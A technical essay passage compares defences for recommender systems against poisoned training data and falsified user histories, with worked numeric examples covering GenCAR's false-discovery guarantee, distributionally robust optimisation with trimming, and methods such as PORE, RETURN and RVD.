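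If the first three p-values had been 0.03, 0.05 and 0.07 instead, none of the five would have been within its limit, and GenCAR would have recommended nothing, which is called abstention. Abstaining always satisfies the guarantee because an empty list contains no false discoveries. A shop would still have to show something, perhaps its bestsellers, and the guarantee wouldn't cover those.

The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee holds only for certain kinds of dependence between the p-values. A stricter version, Benjamini–Yekutieli, allows any dependence but divides α by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. For five candidates the divisor is 2.28, and the first limit falls from 0.02 to 0.009. The lowest p-value in the table, 0.01, is above that limit, and the others miss theirs by more, so the stricter rule would serve none of the five items.

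### What the guarantee covers

The 10% limit is an average over many batches of recommendations. It applies to all users' items pooled together, so one user's list could be entirely misaligned without the pool exceeding the limit.

The main audit used a looser limit of 30%.

| Dataset | Pairs tested | Pairs served | Share labelled misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coat | 1,376 | 16 | 18.8% |
| MovieLens-100K | 16,614 | 241 | 19.5% |
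| MovieLens-1M | 172,586 | 3,891 | 8.9% |
| Amazon-Beauty | 21,840 | 1,487 | 5.4% |
| Amazon-Book | 559,658 | 7,665 | 4.8% |

The share of misaligned items stayed below 30% on every dataset, but GenCAR served only 1.2% to 6.8% of the candidates. On Coat, the 16 remaining pairs could reach at most 16 users.

Wang and colleagues ran this audit separately from the accuracy tests. They measured the gains in Recall at 10 on full, unfiltered lists, but ran the audit on candidate pools built for it. It is therefore unknown how much of the gain would remain after filtering removed most of the items, and many users might get an empty list.

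The guarantee also applies to the language model's labels rather than to users' actual preferences. Wang and colleagues prove that the false discovery rate measured against actual preferences is at most α plus the expected share of served items that the language model wrongly approved. If that share is 15%, a 10% limit guarantees only that the rate is at most 25%. Nobody can measure the share directly, because it depends on what users would have wanted in an environment they haven't experienced.

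In the published examples, a book with a high label is not always a useful recommendation. The language model gave *The Sense of an Ending* a score of 0.90 for one reader, who later chose it. For another reader, it gave 0.85 to *A Simple Plan*, which was already in that reader's history. The book fits the reader's taste, but recommending it again would be of little use.

Finally, misaligned pairs in the calibration data must have scores like those of misaligned pairs in use. The formal condition is exchangeability, which means swapping the two groups' scores wouldn't change their joint distribution. When this condition failed in an experiment on Amazon-Book with a 10% limit, only 73.5% of the served items were aligned, though at least 90% should have been. Calibrating popular and less popular items separately raised the figure to 98.8%.

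The relevant difference in that experiment was popularity, which the researchers could measure. A platform facing a new environment may not know which difference matters. It also needs calibration data from that environment, which is hard to collect before the change happens.

### Can a history separate taste from environment?

Suppose the shop promoted camping gear all summer and Ana bought a lot of it. Either a strong taste for camping or an ordinary taste combined with a strong promotion could explain her history. To hold her taste fixed, GenCAR's encoder must first infer which explanation is correct, and her history may not contain enough information for that.

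GenCAR includes a plot in which the taste and environment vectors form separate groups. This confirms that the encoder produces two different sets of vectors, but a model could divide a history into two parts without either part representing the user's taste.

Felekis, O'Riordan and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Representation Learning for Generalisable Recommendation*, warn that recovering all the hidden causes requires extra assumptions or information that recommendation records may not supply. Their own method for the music service Spotify has a narrower aim. Spotify's past recommendations determine which tracks appear in its data, so a track's vector can absorb information about the listeners who happened to receive it. The method looks for a track representation g(T) that maximises

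I(g(T); Y | Z) − λ I(g(T); Z)

Here T is the track, Y is the listener's response, and Z is the information Spotify has about the listener and the session. I stands for mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. The first term rewards information that helps predict the response, and the second penalises information about the listener.

The researchers first tested this on real user and video features with artificial clicks. They added a misleading feature that was linked to users in training but random in the test. An ordinary model's AUC fell from 0.725 to 0.691 when the link disappeared, while the new model's stayed at about 0.72.

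They then ran a two-week live test with millions of Spotify users. The new model increased track streams by 0.75% and minutes played by 0.50%, and it reduced skips by 0.61%. The two models had performed about equally on recorded data, so the advantage appeared only in the live test. The live result is stronger evidence than recorded data can provide, because real listeners responded to the recommendations.

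The work by Felekis and colleagues supports using causal ideas in training, but not counterfactual recommendation itself. They state that their method doesn't recover the hidden causes or answer counterfactual questions. It also can't remove the effect of influences that Spotify hasn't recorded, which they think almost certainly exist.

### When an attacker has changed the history

GenCAR infers a user's taste from their history, so a false history leads it to infer the wrong taste. Suppose somebody adds toys to Ana's history and her inferred taste moves from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.6). The table shows the scores of two items before and after the change.

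| Item | Vector | Score with original taste | Score with altered taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headlamp | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.82 | 0.51 |
| Doll's house | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.18 | 0.59 |

The doll's house now ranks first. Holding taste fixed makes this worse, because GenCAR carries the same error into every environment it considers.

The statistical test is unlikely to catch the error because its predictor also takes the inferred taste as input. The test therefore checks whether the doll's house suits the false taste, and it does. The calibration pairs came from other users' histories, so the guarantee no longer applies if an attack makes Ana's scores unlike theirs.

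The encoder might attribute the toys to the environment instead of to taste, which would protect Ana. But its training includes no signal that an intruder added them, and an attacker would choose items that look like a real interest. In the *Disagreement as Signals* experiment, a single plausible item distorted predictions for some users.

If the false items are already in the data when GenCAR prepares its examples, they can affect other users too. The five items GenCAR describes to the language model may then include toys, and the filter will accept toys that the model proposes, since the doll's house is now only 0.17 from the inferred taste. Those proposals change the item vectors, which all users share.

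CauseRec may offer a little more protection against an altered history, because it trains the model to tolerate replaced items. However, it replaces items at random, while an attacker picks the items that do the most harm. Poisoning also corrupts the labels. In the earlier example, the fake order makes the gadget the target of one of Ana's training pairs. CauseRec would score her tent and sleeping bag by how well they match the gadget, and it might train the model to treat a genuine purchase as dispensable.

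Zhang and colleagues write that CauseRec's user representations should be less sensitive to attacks on noisy items, but their experiments include no attack, and neither do those for CDR and GenCAR. Yue and colleagues tested adversarial training and Dirichlet sampling against profile pollution, but neither method is counterfactual. The case for CauseRec, CDR and GenCAR as defences therefore rests on how they work and on their accuracy with ordinary data.

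A direct test of GenCAR would alter some users' histories and then run the whole system. The language model would have to judge the recommendations against the original histories, because it would approve the attacker's items if it used the altered ones. The test should also measure how often a promoted item reaches users, with and without the statistical filter.

Counterfactuals can also help attackers. In *The Dark Side of Explanations*, Chen, Silvestri and colleagues (2023) used counterfactual explanations of a recommender's output to poison the recommender.

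## Why a defence against one threat does not cover the other

A false model and a false history can lead to the same wrong recommendation, but they need different repairs. This is true even of a recommender that only adds up counts. For each pair of items, it stores how many users went from the first to the second. It then totals each candidate item's counts from the items in a user's history and recommends the candidate with the highest total.

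Suppose users went from item X to item A 60 times and to item B 40 times, and the system recommends the more frequent next item. Ana's history contains only X, so the system recommends A to her. Thirty fake accounts then each record X followed by B, which raises the count for B to 70. The system now recommends B to Ana and to everyone else whose history is just X. Nobody manipulated Ana's own history, so cleaning it would not change her recommendation.

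Somebody could also leave the true counts unchanged and insert item P into Ana's history. In the genuine data, P led to A 5 times and to B 50 times. Ana's totals become 60 + 5 = 65 for A and 40 + 50 = 90 for B, so she gets B again, while other users still get A. There is no fake account to find, but deleting P from her history restores A.

| Counts | Ana's history | Total for A | Total for B | Recommended | Repair |
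|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | X | 60 | 40 | A | – |
| Poisoned | X | 60 | 70 | B | Remove the fake accounts |
| True | X, P | 65 | 90 | B | Delete P |
| Poisoned | X, P | 65 | 120 | B | Both |

In the last row, removing only the fake accounts leaves 65 against 90, and deleting only P leaves 60 against 70, so the system still recommends B in both cases.

A detector can repair the poisoning without removing the fake accounts completely. If it gives each one a weight w, B's total for an honest history is 40 + 30w, so any weight below two-thirds restores A. But reweighting fake accounts doesn't help in the third row, because none contributed to the counts there.

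Voting doesn't help in the third row either. A model built on a random half of the users has about half of each count, so Ana's totals are roughly 32 and 45. Models built on random subsets of users tend to repeat the error because they all take the same altered history as input.

### What PORE and RETURN take for granted

PORE has the same weakness, because every model that votes on Ana's list was trained on her row. The certificate from Jia and colleagues assumes her row is intact, so even a guarantee against five fake accounts gives no protection if P is in that row.

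RETURN, which removes or replaces items that rarely occur with the rest of a history, makes the opposite assumption, that the model is well trained but the history may be false. *Retrieval-Augmented Purifier for Robust LLM-Empowered Recommendation*, the paper on RETURN, argues that a model trained on perfectly clean data can still go wrong when a user clicks on a few misleading items. That argument is sound for the third row of the table, but RETURN does not address the second row, where the history is genuine.

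The experiments left out poisoning on the grounds that large language models are too expensive to retrain often, and false data have no effect until the model is retrained. That reasoning applies to the recommender but not to the cleaner, RETURN, whose reference is a table of counts. A platform can update this table every day with little computation, so fake accounts could disguise P long before the next training run.

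### What each defender can trust

Researchers have distinguished the two threats for years. *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems* (2018) says that poisoning attacks occur at training time and profile pollution attacks at testing time. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (2024) makes a related distinction between contaminated training data and distribution shift for machine learning in general.

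For a recommender, these differences affect what the defender knows and how much a mistake costs.

| | Fake accounts in the training data | False items in one user's history | Genuine but unusual history |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the platform can trust | The user's own history | The model and other users' records | The user's own history |
| Who is harmed | Potentially every user | One user at first | That user and others like them |
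| Time to decide | Until the next training run | Usually under a second | Under a second, or until the next training run |
| Cost of a wrong decision | Deleting a real customer's data, or training on false data | Deleting a real interest, or following a false one | Deleting the best evidence of what the user wants |

The first and last columns show why the threats conflict. If Ana's history is honest, it is the platform's most reliable evidence about her, whether the model is poisoned or has never seen anyone like her. A cleaner that uses the model's knowledge to correct her history replaces that evidence with something less reliable.

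The platform also has less evidence at inference time than in training. During training, it can see what a user chose next. If Ana bought P and then a related item, P was probably a real interest. At inference time, the next item is not yet known. *A Survey on Robust Sequential Recommendation* therefore sets a different standard for each stage. In training, the model should learn from the items relevant to the known next item. At inference time, the recommendations should cover every motive the history suggests, without being distorted by false items.

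The second standard suggests splitting Ana's list between X and P instead of deleting P. If the list has ten places, the platform can give some to items that go with X and some to items that go with P. This wastes a few places if P is false, but deleting a genuine P would remove a whole interest from the list.

Mistakes at training time affect far more people. According to the same survey, Facebook reported 1.4 billion fake accounts in the last quarter of 2024. If 0.1% of those accounts had been genuine, the mistake would have affected 1.4 million people. Nobody can review that many accounts by hand, so the threshold a platform chooses for flagging accounts matters a great deal.

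### Unusual users: more weight or none?

Defences against distribution shift and defences against fake accounts often use the same signal, a high training loss, and respond to it in opposite ways. Suppose 100 users consist of 90 typical users with a loss of 0.5, 5 genuine users with rare tastes and a loss of 2, and 5 fake accounts, also with a loss of 2. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), in the form that DROS uses, multiplies each user's weight by exp(loss/β₀). With β₀ = 1, typical users get a weight of 1.65 and the others get 7.39. The fake accounts' share of the total is

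5 × 7.39 / (90 × 1.65 + 10 × 7.39) = 0.166

The fake accounts' influence rises from 5% to about 17%, exactly as much as the rare users' does. A defence that drops the 10% of users with the highest loss removes all the fake accounts, but also every rare user. No rule based only on the loss can separate the two groups.

Zhao and colleagues observed this problem in a real dataset. They divided the interactions in Yelp2018 into a majority group (90%) and a minority group (10%) according to how active the users were, then added noise equal to another 10% of the data. DRO, which was supposed to help the minority, gave too much weight to the noise as training continued.

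### Trimming first, then weighting

*DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) combines the two responses. In each batch of training examples, the method drops the fraction ε with the highest losses and applies DRO to the rest. One version, based on conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), minimises the average loss over the worst fraction α of the remaining examples. The method makes a new selection for each batch, so it never permanently deletes a user, but it may drop the same user every time if that user's loss stays high.

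Whether this helps rare users depends on how well the model fits the fake accounts. The table shows the same idea applied to the 100 users above, dropping the worst 5% and then using exponential weights with β₀ = 1. The method breaks ties in loss at random, so the shares are averages.

| Loss of fake accounts | Fake share, weighting only | Rare share, weighting only | Fake share, trimming first | Rare share, trimming first |
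|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 35% | 13% | 0% | 20% |
| 2 | 17% | 17% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 7% | 19% | 8% | 0% |

Trimming works very well against clumsy fakes with a loss of 3. Against fakes that imitate ordinary users closely enough to have a loss of 1, it removes all the rare users and keeps all the fakes. Optimised attacks such as DP are designed to produce this kind of imitation, so a platform can't assume that its fakes will be clumsy.

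Zhai and colleagues tested their method on classification, not recommendation. The three tasks were predicting whether a defendant will reoffend (COMPAS), recognising blond hair in photographs (CelebA) and recognising toxic comments (CivilComments). They measured each model's accuracy on the group of people or comments for which it did worst.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | CVaR | CVaR with trimming |
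|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8% | 68.2% | 69.1% |
| CelebA | 53.9% | 66.4% | 72.2% |
| CivilComments | 64.6% | 63.9% | 68.0% |

Without trimming, CVaR did worse than ordinary training on two of the three datasets, even for the groups it was meant to protect. To test whether outliers were the cause, the researchers removed 1,000 of the 5,049 COMPAS training examples, choosing those with the highest loss. DRO then became accurate and stable. When they reversed 20% of the remaining labels, DRO became worse and unstable again, while the results of ordinary training hardly changed.

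On CelebA, trimming worked best when it dropped 0.5% of each batch, and dropping too much lowered both average and worst-group accuracy. A platform doesn't know what fraction of its data is false, so it may trim too much. If the example contained no fake accounts, dropping 5% of the 95 real users would remove four of the five rare ones.

The method also comes with a guarantee, which says little about small groups. It limits the loss of the worst-off group to the larger of two quantities, one of which is

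(3σ/α) √(ε/(1 − ε))

Here α is the smallest group's share of the clean data, ε is the false share of the training data, and σ² is a limit on the average squared loss. For the 100 users above, this quantity is at least 8.7, while the rare users' actual loss is 2.

Choosing which trained model to use is also difficult. Zhai and colleagues picked the model that did best on its worst group in the validation data, which required a group label for every example. They tried several ways to choose without labels and found none satisfactory. To choose a model their way, a recommender platform would already need to know which of its unusual users were genuine, which is what it was trying to find out.

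### Separate limits for false data and for change

Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, keep the two problems apart in the mathematics. An adversary inspects the clean training examples and replaces a fraction ε of them with anything at all. Separately, the conditions of use may differ from the clean distribution P₀ by up to ρ. The task is

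min over w of [ max E_Q(ℓ), over every Q with W₁(P₀, Q) ≤ ρ ]

where w is the model's parameters and ℓ is the loss. W₁ is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that data would have to move to turn P₀ into Q. The learner never sees P₀, only the corrupted sample.

Li and colleagues avoid KL divergence and related measures because weighting based on them can amplify outliers. They use the Wasserstein distance instead, which turns the worst case into an ordinary loss plus a penalty on the size of w. Minimising that loss requires certain averages over the clean data, which the algorithm estimates with a method that tolerates a limited fraction of false values. The resulting error bound grows in proportion to √ε, so quadrupling the false data at most doubles it.

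They also propose two checks for any combined method. It should reduce to ordinary learning from data with outliers when there is no shift, and to ordinary DRO when there are no outliers. Many earlier combinations fail at least one of these checks, often because they treat false training data as another way the future might differ from the past.

The proof covers models that predict from a weighted sum of fixed features, with a convex loss that doesn't rise too steeply. Matrix factorisation learns the user and item vectors together, so the proof doesn't cover it. The proof also doesn't cover SASRec or other neural recommenders.

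The guarantee also applies to the average loss across users. If an attacker changes only Ana's history out of 10,000, the distribution moves only a ten-thousandth as far as her history did. That change is almost certainly within the limit ρ, and the average loss barely rises, but Ana's list may still be completely wrong.

Methods for recommenders have weaker guarantees so far. DRGO, from Zhao and colleagues, weights clusters of similar users. Its Recall at 20 on Yelp2018 was 0.0168, which fell to 0.0140 without its noise removal and to 0.0141 without its limit on extreme weights. When the researchers replaced up to 25% of the interactions with random false ones, DRGO lost less accuracy than the other methods they tested.

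Random noise is much easier to handle than a coordinated attack. A fake account that resembles a genuine cluster of users joins that cluster and gets the same weight, and limiting extreme weights also limits the help for users with unusual histories. Researchers are still studying the combined problem outside recommendation too. *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (2026), on predicting the time until an event, also starts from the observation that distributionally robust optimisation alone is vulnerable to outliers.

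### Can one defence help with both?

Adversarial training and denoising might still protect against both threats, since each can make a recommender depend less on any single piece of data. In the counting recommender, relying on several items can protect a user from one false item, but it doesn't help when the attacker has corrupted the counts for every item in the history. Suppose Ana's history contains three honest items, each of which led to A 60 times and to B 40 times. Inserting P gives totals of 185 for A and 170 for B, so she still gets A. But if the 30 fake accounts record all three items followed by B, the totals for her honest history are 180 for A and 210 for B, and she gets B.

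Two separate studies of adversarial training on altered histories come closest to testing one defence against both threats. Yue and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced the damage from items swapped at inference time, and Su and colleagues found that it reduced promotion through altered training histories.

The objection is partly right, because adversarial training helps in both situations. But the results aren't comparable, because the studies used different attacks and one measured lost accuracy while the other measured promotion. Much of the damage also remained in both studies. Su and colleagues altered genuine histories, so their results don't show how well this training would work against fake accounts.

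Most of the evidence on defending against fake accounts concerns adversarial training that perturbs the model's parameters, as APR does. This training reduced the promotion of items in most of Zhang and colleagues' tests, but it did almost nothing to reduce the promotion of obscure films in Wang and colleagues' tests on MovieLens-1M. Wang and colleagues concluded that platforms should combine adversarial training with methods that work on the data.

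A defence against poisoning can also run at inference time. *Toward Robust Recommendation via Real-time Vicinal Defense* (2023) describes RVD, which adjusts the model just before it makes a recommendation, using training examples close to the current input. On four datasets, RVD substantially reduced the effect of targeted poisoning without lowering accuracy. The paper also describes an earlier defence, probably adversarial training, as designed for attacks on trained models and weaker against poisoning.

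RVD relies on the current history being accurate, because it uses that history to choose the examples. If P is in Ana's history, the closest examples will probably be users who had both X and P, many of whom went on to B. Adjusting the model on those examples could strengthen the error. The data a defence relies on is therefore a better guide to the threats it covers than the point at which it runs.

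A direct test would evaluate one defended recommender under all four conditions in the first table, which combine clean or poisoned training data with clean or altered histories. It would report accuracy and the promoted item's exposure in each condition. No published test of these defences appears to include all four, partly because most research, like the survey by Zhang and colleagues, has concentrated on training.

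### Combining defences, and in what order

Cleaning the training data should come first, because the model learns from these data and a cleaner such as RETURN builds its reference by counting them. If a platform builds the reference before it removes fake accounts, the cleaner keeps their false associations even after the model has lost them. The RETURN study suggests combining RETURN with earlier methods that clean the training set, but its experiments didn't test this.

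The platform should also look for fake accounts before it gives unusual users more weight. Giving fake accounts more weight makes the model fit them better, so their loss falls and a detector that relies on loss becomes less likely to flag them. Suppose a detector gives the five fake accounts in the earlier example a weight of 0.1 before the exponential weighting. Their share falls from 17% to 2%, and the rare users' share rises to 20%. But if the detector gives the rare users a weight of 0.1 as well, the rare users' share falls to about 2%.

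The detector therefore needs evidence other than loss. LoRec uses a language model's general knowledge, and TH-GNN uses the timing and text of reviews. Someone who buys climbing rope and opera recordings has an unusual history but may post reviews at ordinary times, which would help distinguish them from an attacker. Attackers can imitate ordinary timing, so this evidence helps only until they adapt.

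A certified defence such as PORE limits what cleaning a platform can do beforehand. PORE's proof no longer holds if the platform first cleans all the histories using counts from the whole dataset, because fake accounts can change those counts and therefore which genuine items the cleaner deletes. A detector that learns from all the data and deletes genuine accounts by mistake causes the same problem.

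The solution is to clean the data separately for each of PORE's small models, using only the users in that model's subset. The theorem holds for any training algorithm, so it still applies when cleaning is part of the algorithm. But a subset of 500 users may contain too few records to judge which items belong together. Removing just 15% of RETURN's reference sharply reduced its protection on LastFM.

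At inference time, RETURN needs a detector to choose which histories to clean. Suppose 1% of users are under attack and the detector catches 90% of them. With RETURN's gain of 0.0738 for an attacked user and loss of 0.0441 for an unattacked one on MovieLens-1M, cleaning only the flagged histories improves the average if

0.01 × 0.9 × 0.0738 > 0.99 × f × 0.0441

where f is the share of honest histories that the detector flags by mistake. This requires f to be below about 1.5%. Users with rare tastes would probably make up many of these false alarms, so the platform should measure their results separately. For uncertain cases, it could keep the original history and reserve a few places on the list for items from the cleaned version.

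When the platform confirms an attack, it should correct the stored histories before it repairs or retrains the model. It should then rebuild the cleaner's reference from the corrected histories, because repairing the model leaves the old counts in place.
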